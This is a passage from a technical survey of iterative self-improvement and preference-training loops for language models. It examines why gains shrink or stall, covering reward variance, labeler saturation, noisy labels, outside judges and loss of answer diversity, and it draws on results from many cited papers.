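The rise and fall comes from changes in the variance of the reward. Let $s = T/\beta$ measure the total amount of optimization. The formulas in *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) imply that the expected reward increases with $s$ at a rate equal to the variance of the reward under the current policy. For right-or-wrong rewards, this variance is $p(1-p)$, so a policy learns fastest on prompts that it gets right about half the time. The variance is 0.16 at $p = 0.2$, peaks at 0.25 when $p = 0.5$, and drops to 0.01 at $p = 0.99$.

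Benchmark scores are averages over many prompts, and the average curve can look different from any single prompt's curve. In the last row of the table, the easy prompts have made nearly all their gains after two rounds, while the hard ones have barely improved. The average gain drops to 0.07 in the second round, then recovers as the hard prompts reach the steep part of their curve. A team that stopped after round two would report diminishing returns with more than half of the eventual improvement still to come.

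For small updates there is an exact expression for this effect. If $\bar p$ is the average accuracy, the average rate of improvement is

$$\bar p\,(1 - \bar p) - \mathrm{Var}(p)$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(p)$ is the variance of accuracy across prompts. At an average of 50%, improvement is fastest if the policy solves every problem half the time. It is zero if the policy always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. An average score therefore says little about how much the next round can add.

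Very hard prompts also make the ceiling harder to define. A language model gives almost every possible answer at least a tiny probability, so in the exact model the policy eventually solves every prompt. But if a correct answer starts at one in a billion, it takes more than ten ideal rounds at $\beta = 0.5$ to reach even odds, and a real loop with 30 samples per prompt would almost certainly never sample it. In practice, the ceiling depends on which good answers get sampled.

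### Telling shrinkage from a stall

In the ideal model, gains shrink only if the remaining headroom also shrinks. For a single prompt, each ideal round removes a larger share of the remaining errors than the last (56%, 81% and 86% in the $\beta = 0.5$ example). In the GSM8K run of Pang and colleagues, that share fell from 39% to 18%, 14% and 3%. If all problems are about equally hard, the shrinking distance to 100% accuracy therefore does not explain the run's shrinking gains.

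The gains could have shrunk because many of the problems were out of the policy's reach. If the highest score it could reach was 82%, the four rounds closed 66%, 55%, 78% and 56% of the remaining distance, with no slowdown. The same scores could also come from a loop that stalled well below a higher ceiling. Because 82% was chosen to fit the scores, deciding between these explanations requires separate evidence about what the policy could still have reached.

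Falling scores are easier to interpret. The variance of the reward is never negative, so in the ideal model the expected reward never falls. If the training reward is also the test score, and the test prompts resemble the training prompts, a drop in the score means that one of the model's assumptions has failed. Shrinking headroom cannot explain the third-round drops of nearly 7 points in the two DICE runs, but accurate optimization of a reward that differs from the test judge's preferences could.

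The assumption of a fixed reward can also fail because preferences are inconsistent. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no fixed reward fits their choices. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) study a loop that rewards an answer more the more often it beats answers from the current policy. They prove that with such cyclic preferences, and with the reference model fully refreshed each round, the loop circles around the balanced policy without settling. When preferences form a consistent and sufficiently regular ranking, the same loop converges on the top answer and stops producing any others.

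Preference cycles seem to be uncommon, at least in this dataset, which was derived from human ratings of model answers. It contains 4,924 sets of preferences with a regular ranking and 118 with cycles. Each comparison used a randomly chosen quality, such as helpfulness or correctness, so the number of cycles depends partly on how the dataset was built. The experiments also simulate probabilities over four answers rather than training a language model. Cycles may cause win rates to fall, but they can't affect a math run where every answer is simply right or wrong.

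### When the model is its own source of reward

A model that grades its own answers lacks the outside information an automatic check provides, and its ceiling may be much lower. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) start from the point that self-training cannot create information the model lacks. They propose that it works by "sharpening", or moving probability towards answers the model already rates highly. In the version they analyze mathematically, an answer's reward is its log-probability under the starting model. On nearly every prompt, a sharpened model gives nearly all its probability to the answer the starting model found most likely.

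They prove that the number of samples needed for this grows, in the worst case, with the average of $1/\pi_0(y^* \mid x)$, where $y^*$ is the most likely answer. If that answer has a probability of 1 in 1,000, a method that only samples from the starting model needs on the order of a thousand samples per prompt. Fine-tuning on the best of many samples comes close to this limit if the model can represent the resulting distribution. A variant of DPO also succeeds if we also assume that the top answer leads the others by a clear margin and that the policies considered stay close enough to the starting model. An algorithm that deliberately explores unfamiliar answers can sometimes use fewer samples.

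These theorems concern likely answers. That likely answers are also good is a separate assumption, which Huang and colleagues support with experiments in which picking the most likely of 50 samples often beat greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step. When the assumption fails, sharpening makes the model worse. Suppose the right answer has probability 0.4, a wrong one has 0.6, and $\beta = 1$. With the log-probability under the starting model as the reward, three ideal rounds lower the right answer's probability to 0.31, 0.23 and then 0.16. If it starts at 0.6 instead, it rises to 0.69, 0.77 and then 0.84.

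If 70% of prompts are of the second kind and 30% are of the first, average accuracy starts at 54% and gains 3.7, 3.2 and 2.5 points in successive rounds. It approaches but never exceeds 70%, because the policy comes to put nearly all its probability on wrong answers for the other 30% of prompts. The optimization is perfect throughout, so the ceiling comes entirely from the reward.

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measure the potential gain from a self-graded round before any training takes place. Their generation-verification gap is the accuracy of a model's answers after reweighting them by the verifier's scores, minus the accuracy of the original answers. The gain of a round is at least this gap minus the error made in training the model to imitate the reweighted answers, which follows almost directly from the definitions. They also show that the gap is positive if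 the verifier's weights correlate positively with true quality on every prompt, but whether a given model meets that condition has to be tested.

In the main iterative experiment, Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters reasoned in writing about whether their own GSM8K solutions were correct, then trained on the ones they approved. The gap fell almost to zero in two or three rounds, at a similar pace for all model sizes, and in four rounds on MATH. At the start, the 7B model answered 53% of the questions correctly, and filtering by its own judgments added only 4 points. A perfect check would have removed every wrong answer to any question with at least one correct sample, so headroom was not the main limit at that stage.

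Their results also suggest that some first-round gains happen only once. For the 7B and 14B models, accuracy after the first round was higher than the initial accuracy plus the gap. Song and colleagues attribute this discrepancy, which disappeared after one round, to answers that now followed the required format. A policy can learn the format only once, so the second round looks weaker even if the policy keeps improving at mathematics at the same pace.

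On some tasks, models had plenty of room to improve, but filtering answers by their own judgments barely helped. Qwen-2 72B answered 41% of Natural Questions correctly, and filtering changed this by less than half a percentage point. Judging a factual answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. On small sudoku puzzles, the same model solved 9%, and filtering added 17 percentage points. Filtering helps on a checkable task only if the model can check the answers, and the smaller Qwen-2 models gained almost nothing on these puzzles.

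Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, turn the same idea into a curve. Let $G$ be the gap between the model's uncertainty about its ordinary answers and its uncertainty about the answers it selects as best. They assume that the gap drives improvement in both generating and selecting, and that generating improves faster. With a linear approximation this gives

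$$G(t) = G_\infty + (G_0 - G_\infty)\,e^{-ct}$$

where $t$ counts passes of training, $c$ is a positive constant, and $G_0$ and $G_\infty$ are the initial and final gaps. Improvement slows exponentially from the start, with no initial acceleration. Sun and colleagues report good fits on several models, but they assume the driving equations and do not derive them from how networks learn. The curve also describes uncertainty, which can fall while accuracy stands still. A fitted ceiling does not reveal what sets it, as with the 82% above.

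Majority voting offers separate evidence on that ceiling. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) treats the vote as a verifier, so there is a positive gap whenever the most common of several answers is right more often than a single answer. Before training, Pang and colleagues' model scored 15.1 points higher with a vote over 32 answers than with a single answer. The difference was 7.1 points after both the third and fourth rounds, although single-answer accuracy had almost stopped rising by the fourth. The final model could reach 88.7% on the test by voting over its own samples, so it is doubtful that 82% was the ceiling and more likely that training stalled. This evidence is indirect because the loop never trained on the test problems. The policy may have had little left to learn from its training problems and failed to apply what it had learned to the test.

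## Does the labeler stop telling better answers from worse ones?

A policy can also stop improving because its labels no longer carry much information. Labeler saturation means the labeler can no longer tell the policy's better answers from its worse ones, even though better answers are still possible. This can happen even if the labeler stays the same, because two good answers are harder to rank than a good one and a bad one.

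Suppose a labeler scores answers on a five-point scale, and each score equals the answer's true quality plus a random error with a standard deviation of half a point. The labeler ranks two answers correctly 92% of the time if their true quality differs by one point, but only 61% of the time if it differs by 0.2 points. Also, once most answers score close to 5, the labeler has little room to score a better one higher, and many pairs end in a tie or near-tie.

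A fixed rubric, which awards points for meeting listed criteria, can stop separating better answers from worse ones in the same way in group-based reinforcement learning. These methods score several answers to a prompt and reward each one for how far its score is above the group's average. If every answer meets nearly all the criteria, the scores barely differ and the policy learns little from the group. Some versions divide each score's difference from the average by the group's standard deviation, which magnifies whatever small and possibly accidental differences remain.

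### How wrong labels weaken training

Suppose a labeler picks the wrong answer with probability $e$, regardless of the pair. A correct label pushes the policy in the useful direction, and a wrong label pushes it equally far the other way. The average push, as a share of what perfect labels would give, is

$$(1-e) - e = 1 - 2e$$

A labeler that is right 90% of the time preserves 80% of the signal in the update. That share falls to 40% when the labeler is right 70% of the time, 20% at 60%, and zero at 50%. The random part of the update doesn't shrink along with the signal, so matching the signal-to-noise ratio of an error-free labeler takes roughly $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many pairs, where $e$ is the labeler's error rate. A labeler that is right 60% of the time needs about 25 times as many.

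For DPO the formula is exact at the start of a round, when every pair has the same weight of 0.5. As training continues, the average gradient is proportional to $(1-e) - \sigma(z)$, where $z$ is $\beta$ times the difference between the two log ratios. The push stops when $\sigma(z) = 1-e$. With $\beta = 0.1$, this happens at a difference of about 22 between the log ratios if 10% of the labels are wrong, and at about 4 if 40% are wrong. Noisy labels therefore both slow a round down and end its useful part earlier. (A policy that memorizes individual pairs can go past this point, but it then learns the wrong labels too.)

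The *TPMM-DPO* baseline gives a rough check of the formula. Flipping 10% of the labels should multiply the signal by 0.8, and the first-round gain dropped from 8.2 to 6.8 points, close to the predicted 6.6. This is weak support, because the difference between the two runs is within sampling error. The formula also doesn't explain why the noisy run later fell on prompts from another dataset. As long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, evenly spread errors weaken the average signal without reversing it. A fall requires something else, such as too few pairs to average out the noise, or errors that all favor the same kind of answer, such as longer ones.

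### Training the judge along with the policy

If a model judges its own answers, one remedy is to train it to judge better too. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts per round and scored each answer 11 times. The average score was the label. The model then compared pairs of its own judgments and chose the one that applied the scoring instructions better. The first two rounds trained it on preference pairs made from these choices as well as on answers, and the last two only on answers.

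The baseline was Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding method, with the same starting model and added length control but no judge training. All values in the table are percentages. For agreement, a tie counts as half right.

| Measure | Run | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled win rate | Self-rewarding | 25.5 | 26.9 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 35.5 |
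| | Meta-rewarding | 25.5 | 27.9 | 32.7 | 35.5 | 39.4 |
| Agreement with GPT-4, pairs chosen by the judge | Self-rewarding | 61.7 | 55.2 | 54.9 | 61.1 | 64.4 |
| | Meta-rewarding | 61.7 | 60.1 | 61.6 | 63.4 | 64.5 |
| Agreement with GPT-4, pairs labeled by GPT-4 | Self-rewarding | 51.5 | 56.5 | 52.7 | 55.7 | 53.0 |
| | Meta-rewarding | 51.5 | 56.5 | 55.1 | 58.6 | 57.4 |
| Agreement with human rankings | Self-rewarding | 63.2 | 63.0 | 64.1 | 60.2 | 61.5 |
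| | Meta-rewarding | 63.2 | 57.7 | 66.6 | 63.4 | 63.0 |

The two runs diverge mainly in the fourth round, when the baseline gained 0.6 points and the meta-rewarding run gained 4.0. The choice of length setting doesn't explain the baseline's stall, since three settings in that round gave win rates between 34.7% and 35.8%. But each method has only one reported run, and the final difference of 4 points is less than two standard errors.

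The judge's measured accuracy explains little of this difference. In each run, the round-three model labeled the pairs for round four. On pairs they chose themselves, the two models agreed with GPT-4 61.1% and 63.4% of the time. After round four their agreement rates were level, although only one policy was still improving. The meta-rewarding judge scored 3 to 4 points higher on the test with GPT-4's labels, but that test has 170 pairs and a standard error of almost 4 points. Agreement with human rankings peaked in the second round for both runs. The paper attributes this to the growing difference between the model's answers and the human-written ones in the human-ranking test.

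None of these tests directly measures saturation. Each used a fixed set of answers from the starting model or from people, so the tests can detect a change in the judge but not whether the policy's newer answers are becoming harder to rank. The test with GPT-4's labels also left out every pair on which GPT-4 changed its choice when the order of the answers was swapped, which removes many close pairs, where saturation should show up first.

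The scores bunched near the top, partly because of judge training. When the model compared two judgments with different scores, it preferred the higher-scoring one 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. After two rounds of judge training, the average score for a fixed set of starting-model answers rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7, so the judge was giving higher scores for the same quality. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* lists ties and scores near the maximum among its limitations, because they make further improvement hard to detect. Even so, the win rate kept rising. The judge had started giving fractional scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, which preserved some distinctions between good answers.

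### Too much confidence in doubtful labels

DPO treats a judge's choice as certain even when the judge can't tell which of two similar answers is better. In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) argue that this overconfidence makes errors build up over rounds, because each trained policy labels the answers for the next round. Their labeler is the implicit reward, as in DICE. They propose trusting labels less when the current model and the previous one rank answers differently.

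In each round, the policy writes five answers per prompt, and both models rank them. The consistency rate $C$ is the share of answer pairs that the two models put in the same order, averaged over all prompts. (Wang and colleagues calculate it from Kendall's $\tau$, a standard measure of rank correlation, as $(\tau+1)/2$.) The training loss is then

$$C\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_w, y_l) + (1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_l, y_w)$$

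The second term swaps the chosen and rejected answers. The gradient is proportional to $C - \sigma(z)$, the formula for noisy labels with $C$ in place of $1-e$. So CREAM trains as if a fraction $1-C$ of the labels were wrong, and it stops widening the gap between two answers when $\sigma(z)$ reaches $C$.

Llama 3 averaged 80.2% accuracy on five tests of reasoning and knowledge after supervised fine-tuning. Over five preference rounds, its average was 81.0%, 80.7%, 79.3%, 75.6% and 68.6% with ordinary self-rewarding, and 81.7%, 83.4%, 83.7%, 83.1% and 82.7% with CREAM. Ordinary self-rewarding lost more accuracy each round, from 0.3 points in the second to 7.0 in the fifth, as one would expect if errors compound. CREAM's regularizer prevented this collapse, but accuracy stopped improving after the third round.

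A smaller training signal may account for part of CREAM's benefit. Multiplying the ordinary DPO loss by 0.25 gave 81.3% in both of the first two rounds, which removed the second-round fall. CREAM was still 2 points higher after two rounds, so it did more than slow training down.

Consistency is also an imperfect substitute for accuracy, because two successive models can share the same mistake and will agree more often if little changed between them. The average $C$ reported for the first preference round, 0.39, is hard to reconcile with the method, since the loss favors the answer that the labeler rejected whenever $C$ is below 0.5. Wang and colleagues call this value acceptable, but another of their tables gives 0.73 for what appears to be the same comparison. Softer labels helped in the experiments, but the consistency rate may not have identified the unreliable labels.

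### When chosen and rejected answers converge

Another remedy is to make the pairs easier to rank without changing the judge. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran four rounds of self-rewarding on Llama 3.1 8B and had GPT-4o-mini score the chosen and rejected answers. The gap between the two scores shrank to about a ninth of its initial size. Because GPT-4o-mini stayed the same throughout, its scores are more direct evidence that the answers converged in quality than scores from the policy's own changing judge.

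They also prove a bound on the DPO gradient for a pair. The gradient depends on the difference between two vectors, one for each answer, and the length of this difference is at most a constant times the distance between the model's internal representations of the answers. As the representations converge, the gradient should vanish. However, the constant depends on the pair, and they don't prove that it stays bounded over training.

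The model kept improving throughout the run. Its length-controlled win rate started at 8.7%, then rose by 4.6, 3.7, 0.5 and 2.4 percentage points. The last gain was about half the size of the first, while the score gap shrank much more, by a factor of nine.

Their method widens the gap from both sides:

1. The current model and the original fine-tuned model each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current model scores them all.
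2. The current model's best answer becomes the chosen one. The rejected answer is the lowest-scoring one from either model, which keeps weak answers from the past available.
3. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more answers.
4. If the future model's best answer scores higher than the chosen one, it takes its place. The current model then trains on the updated pairs to complete the round.

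Each round trains two models, so Wang and colleagues compared two rounds of this method with four ordinary ones. The ablation removed the future model but kept the past one:

| Length-controlled win rate (%) | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-rewarding | 8.7 | 13.3 | 17.0 | 17.5 | 19.9 |
| Past model for rejected answers only | 8.7 | 14.4 | 21.0 | 24.8 | 25.7 |
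| Past and future models | 8.7 | 20.5 | 27.9 | – | – |

(The ablation table in the paper gives 24.1% for the first round of the full method, but three other tables give 20.5%.)

Most of the improvement over the ordinary loop came from the past model's rejected answers. They added 5.8 points by the fourth round, which supports the idea that small gaps had been limiting the policy's improvement. But the run that used them gained 5.6, 6.6, 3.8 and 1.0 points in successive rounds, so it too had nearly stopped improving by the fourth. The full method ran for only two rounds, and the future model was not tested alone.

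It is a little surprising that old rejected answers work well, because pairs from the current policy are usually better training data. One explanation is that only the rejected answer was old, and the chosen one was still recent. A clear contrast between the two answers may also help more than a rejected answer that shows the policy's current mistakes, at least when the judge is weak.

### Two internal judges that disagree

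A DPO-trained model can label answers in two ways, by grading them in writing or by ranking them by implicit reward. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo et al., 2025) compared the two methods over three rounds of self-rewarding on Mistral-7B. They disagreed on 49.5% of newly generated pairs in the first round, 50.3% in the second and 52.5% in the third.

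Two coin tosses would disagree about as often. If the labelers have independent error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$ and disagree on a share $d$ of pairs, then

$$1 - 2d = (1-2e_1)(1-2e_2)$$

At $d = 0.5$ the left side is zero, so at least one of the labelers must be no better than chance. Real errors may not be independent, but a separate test supports the same conclusion. On RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs with known preferences, the written judge was right only about half the time, and the implicit reward did better.

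The disagreement was already close to 50% after the first round, so this labeler was probably too weak from the start rather than saturating later. The policy's length-controlled win rate went from 10.7% to 12.6%, 11.4% and 10.7%. These changes are all within about 1.3 standard errors, so the apparent short improvement and stall could be noise. Flat win rates alone can't show whether a labeler has stopped working or never worked.

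Zhou and colleagues then trained the two labelers to agree with each other, and used a pair for DPO only when the labelers agreed on it. The win rate rose from 10.8% to 14.5%, 18.5% and 24.9%, with a larger gain in each round. When they started from the stronger Mistral-7B-Instruct, the gains were 6.8, 6.0 and 0.2 points. Better internal labels raised the final score for both starting models, but prevented a third-round stall only for the weaker one.

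### Replacing the labeler

If a weak judge causes the stall, a stronger outside labeler should fix it. Three of these papers ran the loop for at least two rounds with the policy's own labels and again with an outside labeler, changing nothing else. The table's first five rows give length-controlled win rates, and the last four give average accuracy on the five tests.

| Run | Labeler | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Gains |
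|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, Mistral-7B | written self-judgment | 10.7 | 12.6 | 11.4 | 10.7 | – | +1.9, −1.2, −0.6 |
| | Skywork reward model | 10.2 | 12.1 | 14.1 | 15.9 | – | +1.9, +2.0, +1.8 |
| *Temporal Self-Rewarding*, ordinary loop, Llama 3.1 8B | written self-judgment | 8.7 | 13.3 | 17.0 | 17.5 | 19.9 | +4.6, +3.7, +0.5, +2.4 |
| | AutoJ-6B judge | 8.7 | 16.3 | 18.2 | 19.6 | 21.0 | +7.6, +1.9, +1.5, +1.3 |
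| | AutoJ-13B judge | 8.7 | 14.6 | 19.4 | 21.4 | 19.6 | +5.9, +4.8, +2.0, −1.8 |
| *CREAM*, ordinary loop, Llama 3 | implicit reward | 80.2 | 81.0 | 80.7 | – | – | +0.8, −0.3 |
| | outside reward model | 80.2 | 83.1 | 82.1 | – | – | +2.9, −1.0 |
| *CREAM*, ordinary loop, Llama 2 | implicit reward | 49.4 | 48.0 | 40.1 | – | – | −1.4, −7.9 |
| | outside reward model | 49.4 | 58.9 | 59.4 | – | – | +9.5, +0.5 |

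Only the Mistral-7B run clearly supports the fix. With the Skywork model as labeler, the policy gained about 2 points in every round, although three rounds are too few to show how long the gains would have continued.

The outside labeler was InternLM2, a dedicated reward model that was also given the correct answers for the training tasks. In the Llama 2 run, it prevented a collapse and raised accuracy by almost 10 points, but nearly all of that gain came in the first round. With Llama 3, it led to a higher first-round score than the policy's own labels did, but a larger fall afterward. Almost all of that fall was on GSM8K, where accuracy dropped from 80.8% to 76.0%, about three standard errors. The average of the other four tests didn't change.

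The two AutoJ judges also raised most scores without removing the slowdown. With AutoJ-13B, the length-controlled win rate fell in the fourth round while the raw win rate rose from 28.1% to 28.9%. That drop is only about one standard error, but the same judge produced a clearer one in the two-round method with past and future models, where the length-controlled rate fell from 26.6% to 19.9% while the raw rate rose from 31.3% to 35.4%. Longer answers probably account for much of the apparent progress there. An outside judge can be more accurate overall and still have a bias that training amplifies.

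A larger labeler can give worse results from the first round. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* reports one round in which Starling-RM-34B, an outside reward model, replaced the policy's own judgments. The length-controlled win rate was 24.6%, compared with 27.9% for self-judgment and 25.5% before training. The paper suggests that the reward model's preference for long answers was the reason.

These experiments show that label quality affects how well a policy performs, but not why it stops improving. An outside labeler also has to rank answers that become more similar, so a later stall could still be saturation at a higher level of performance. Tasks with automatic checks provide stronger evidence against saturation as a general explanation. Pang and colleagues' GSM8K run plateaued and the Lean runs declined, even though their checks did not become less accurate as the policy improved.

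### Measuring the labeler in every round

The missing measurement is how often the labeler agrees with a trusted labeler on each round's pairs. After every round, a team could have human annotators or a much stronger judge relabel a random sample of the new training pairs without seeing the original labels. If the trusted labels are accurate, an agreement rate of $a$ leaves a signal of about $2a-1$. A fall in agreement from 70% to 60% would therefore halve the signal, from 0.4 to 0.2. With 180 pairs per round, that fall would equal two standard errors, and a team would need about 350 pairs per round to detect it four times out of five.

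The sample must include the close pairs. The trusted labeler should see each pair twice, with the answers in both orders, and the team should report how often the labeler's choice changes. If it changes more often from round to round, the answers are becoming harder for any labeler to rank.

The team could also save the labeler from every round and test each version on the pairs from all rounds. If later versions are less accurate on the same pairs, the labeler has deteriorated. If the same version is less accurate on newer pairs, the pairs have become harder. Finally, the team could relabel the pairs from a stalled round with the trusted labeler and repeat that round from the same starting weights. If labeler saturation caused the stall, the repeated round should bring a clear gain.

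## Do the samples become too alike?

If the 30 samples for a prompt are nearly identical, comparing them teaches the policy little, even with a perfect labeler. This diversity loss can happen with or without the convergence in score between chosen and rejected answers, since two equally good answers may have little else in common.

Diversity falls from round to round in several runs. It is much less clear that this stops progress, and the closest test with DPO suggests that it doesn't.

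### How preference training narrows the answers

The ideal update described earlier moves probability from bad answers to good ones, but it preserves the relative probabilities of answers with the same reward. *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (2025) derives this for standard DPO and points out that if the reference model heavily favors one correct solution, DPO does not correct the imbalance.

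Rewards are rarely exactly equal, however. Suppose a labeler slightly prefers one of two good phrasings, and each round multiplies its probability relative to the other by 1.5. After five rounds, that ratio has grown by a factor of 7.6. Repeated fine-tuning can amplify other traits in the same way. Without a KL term, even exact ties don't prevent the samples from becoming too alike. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that a policy already earns the maximum reward if it always gives the same one of several top-scoring answers.

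Finite sampling also removes variety. If a model learns each round to reproduce $N$ of its own samples exactly, with no labeler involved, the chance that two of its answers differ shrinks by a fraction $1/N$ on average. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) gives this result for repeated self-imitation. Five rounds would remove 41% of this diversity with 10 samples per prompt and 16% with 30. The loss compounds because an answer that drops out of one round's samples is harder to find in the next. These figures only illustrate the effect, since a real loop also selects answers, and what the model learns from one prompt affects its answers to others.

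The training method also affects how much variety is lost. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) compares several methods in a simplified model of training. Under STaR, which fine-tunes a model on its own correct answers, if one correct answer starts out slightly more common than another, its lead grows until it has all the probability. DPO instead evens out the probabilities of the preferred answers. On this theory, iterative DPO should preserve more variety among correct answers than STaR does.

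Lanchantin and colleagues nevertheless found a large loss of diversity with DPO when the model generated its training answers as it was being trained. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation, and rewarded answers in the required format. To measure diversity, they drew 10,000 samples and divided the number of different values for each attribute by the number of valid answers. Averaged over the three attributes, this score was 24.1% before training, 20.4% after DPO on a fixed set of answers, and 8.5% after DPO on fresh answers at every step. This fits the idea that the loss compounds, although the task used only one prompt and may exaggerate the effect.

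### Measures of diversity

Researchers use several measures, which capture different kinds of sameness.

- Entropy is $H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability of answer $i$. It is zero if the policy always gives the same answer and highest if all answers are equally likely. Because nobody can list every possible answer, papers often report the entropy of the next token instead.
- Distinct n-grams measures how many different word sequences appear in a set of answers, usually for sequences of one to five words.
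- Distinct answers counts different final answers. For math, distinct equations gives the share of equations in the solutions that are unique.
- Embedding distance first turns each answer into a vector that represents its meaning. The score is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the vectors, so higher values mean more varied answers.
- The difference between pass@k and pass@1 shows how much a policy gains from extra attempts. If every attempt gives the same answer, the two are equal.

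Token entropy can be a misleading measure of how varied a model's samples are. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation (training a model on guidance from itself), cites a case in which Qwen3-8B's pass@1 rose from 71.9% to 73.4% while its pass@16 fell from 83.6% to 78.5%. This model had higher token entropy than one trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, but its attempts varied less in which problems they could solve.

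Wording can also stay varied while the ideas converge. *REI* (2026) tracked six signals over 50 steps of reinforcement learning on an idea-generation task. Seven training methods looked similar at the token level and lost only a little surface variety. The main change was that the ideas drifted towards one of five categories.

### What happens over successive rounds

*Progress or Regress?* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2025, first released in 2024) is the fullest study of diversity in this kind of loop. They trained Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on four tasks: CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions), GSM8K, MATH and MBPP (short programs). They began with supervised fine-tuning, which they count as the first of five iterations. They then trained each model for four rounds on its own answers, with 50 samples per problem, labeled using the known answers.

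They compared three methods. Iterative SFT fine-tuned the model on its correct answers, iterative DPO trained it on pairs of correct and incorrect answers, and the third method alternated between the two. The table gives the best pass@1, in percent, from each run for Mistral 7B, the only model whose diversity they report.

| Task | After initial fine-tuning | Iterative SFT | Iterative DPO | Alternating |
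|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 73.4 | 77.8 | 79.9 | 79.6 |
| GSM8K | 61.8 | 68.9 | 71.0 | 72.8 |
| MATH | 11.6 | 15.4 | 15.3 | 17.6 |
| MBPP | 35.2 | 35.8 | 37.0 | 36.4 |

The gains printed in the paper's plots imply a starting score of 13.9% on MATH, which would make the improvement there smaller. Scores for all three models generally rose, then flattened or fell slightly after four or five iterations.

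Wu and colleagues sampled 50 answers per problem at a temperature of 0.75 after each iteration. Distinct n-grams, embedding distance and distinct equations all declined throughout under all three methods, though iterative DPO kept slightly more variety in meaning than iterative SFT, as the theory above would predict. By scoring correct and incorrect answers separately, they found that the correct answers also became more alike, so the decline wasn't simply due to wrong answers disappearing.

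Their sampling settings may have contributed. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely than they are under the policy. At 0.75, odds of 4 to 1 become about 6 to 1. They also excluded the least likely tokens at each step, so the training pairs started out less varied than the policy's own distribution.

Wu and colleagues then looked at the problems that each later model solved but the fine-tuned starting model missed. With up to 64 attempts, the starting model could solve nearly all of them. The researchers conclude that the loop mainly taught the policy to choose answers it could already produce. That conclusion is reasonable for math and code, but the evidence for it is weak on CommonsenseQA, where 64 random guesses among five options would almost certainly include the right one.

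The result on unfamiliar problems is more mixed than the paper's abstract suggests. After training on GSM8K, the models took a test of MATH algebra problems with five levels of difficulty. Iterative SFT and the alternating method lowered accuracy, but iterative DPO raised it. Wu and colleagues argue that DPO improved on easy problems at the expense of hard ones, because the relative gap

$$\frac{\text{accuracy on level 1} - \text{accuracy on level 5}}{\text{accuracy on level 1}}$$

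widened. That doesn't follow from the gap alone. If accuracy rose from 40% to 60% on the easiest level and from 10% to 12% on the hardest, the gap would widen from 0.75 to 0.80, although both had improved. The suggestion that lower diversity caused the poorer generalization is also untested.

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tracked similar measures over nine rounds in *B-STAR*, but they used self-training instead of DPO. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B on selected answers to MATH problems, without contrasting them with rejected ones. They drew 32 samples per problem at a temperature of 1.0. To measure exploration, they also introduced Pass@K-S, the share of problems with at least $S$ different correct answers among $K$ samples.

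When the loop kept every answer with the right final result, the number of distinct equations fell sharply. Pass@K-S rose at first and then declined, and pass@32 ended close to that of ordinary fine-tuning. Adding a process reward model to the answer check largely prevented the loss of diversity, but more varied answers did not reliably lead to a better first attempt. In the main comparison, the addition raised pass@1 on MATH only from 23.0% to 23.2%, even though pass@32 was 5.4 points higher. On GSM8K, pass@1 rose by 2.8 points.

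### When does the loop collapse to one answer?

In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen and colleagues derive conditions for complete collapse. They study a relative of DPO called identity preference optimization, on one prompt with a fixed list of possible answers. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that a labeler prefers answer $i$ to answer $j$. Each round gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(i) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}^{(t)}(i)\, \exp\Big(\eta \sum_j P_{ij}\,\mu_t(j)\Big)$$

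The sum is the average win rate of answer $i$ against answers drawn from the sampling distribution $\mu_t$. The step size $\eta$ plays the role of $1/\beta$ in DPO. Two other settings control how far the loop feeds on itself:

$$\mu_t = \lambda\,\pi_t + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_0, \qquad \pi_{\text{ref}}^{(t)} \propto \pi_t^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1-\alpha}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, all samples come from the current policy, and with $\lambda = 0$ they all come from a fixed distribution $\pi_0$. With $\alpha = 1$, the current policy becomes the reference model for the next round, as in most iterative DPO runs. With $\alpha = 0$, the reference model never changes.

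Their theorem on collapse to the top answer, mentioned earlier, assumes that the answers have a consistent ranking, that preferences never weaken as the gap in rank grows, and that each answer has a real advantage over the next. If $\alpha = 1$, then from some round on, entropy falls every round and approaches zero. Drawing some samples from a fixed distribution doesn't prevent this, because each round still adds to the advantage built up in earlier rounds.

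Mixing in a fixed reference model limits the advantage. When the policy stops changing, the update equation implies that the log-odds between two answers differ from those in the fixed reference model by

$$\frac{\eta \times \text{difference in win rate}}{1-\alpha}$$

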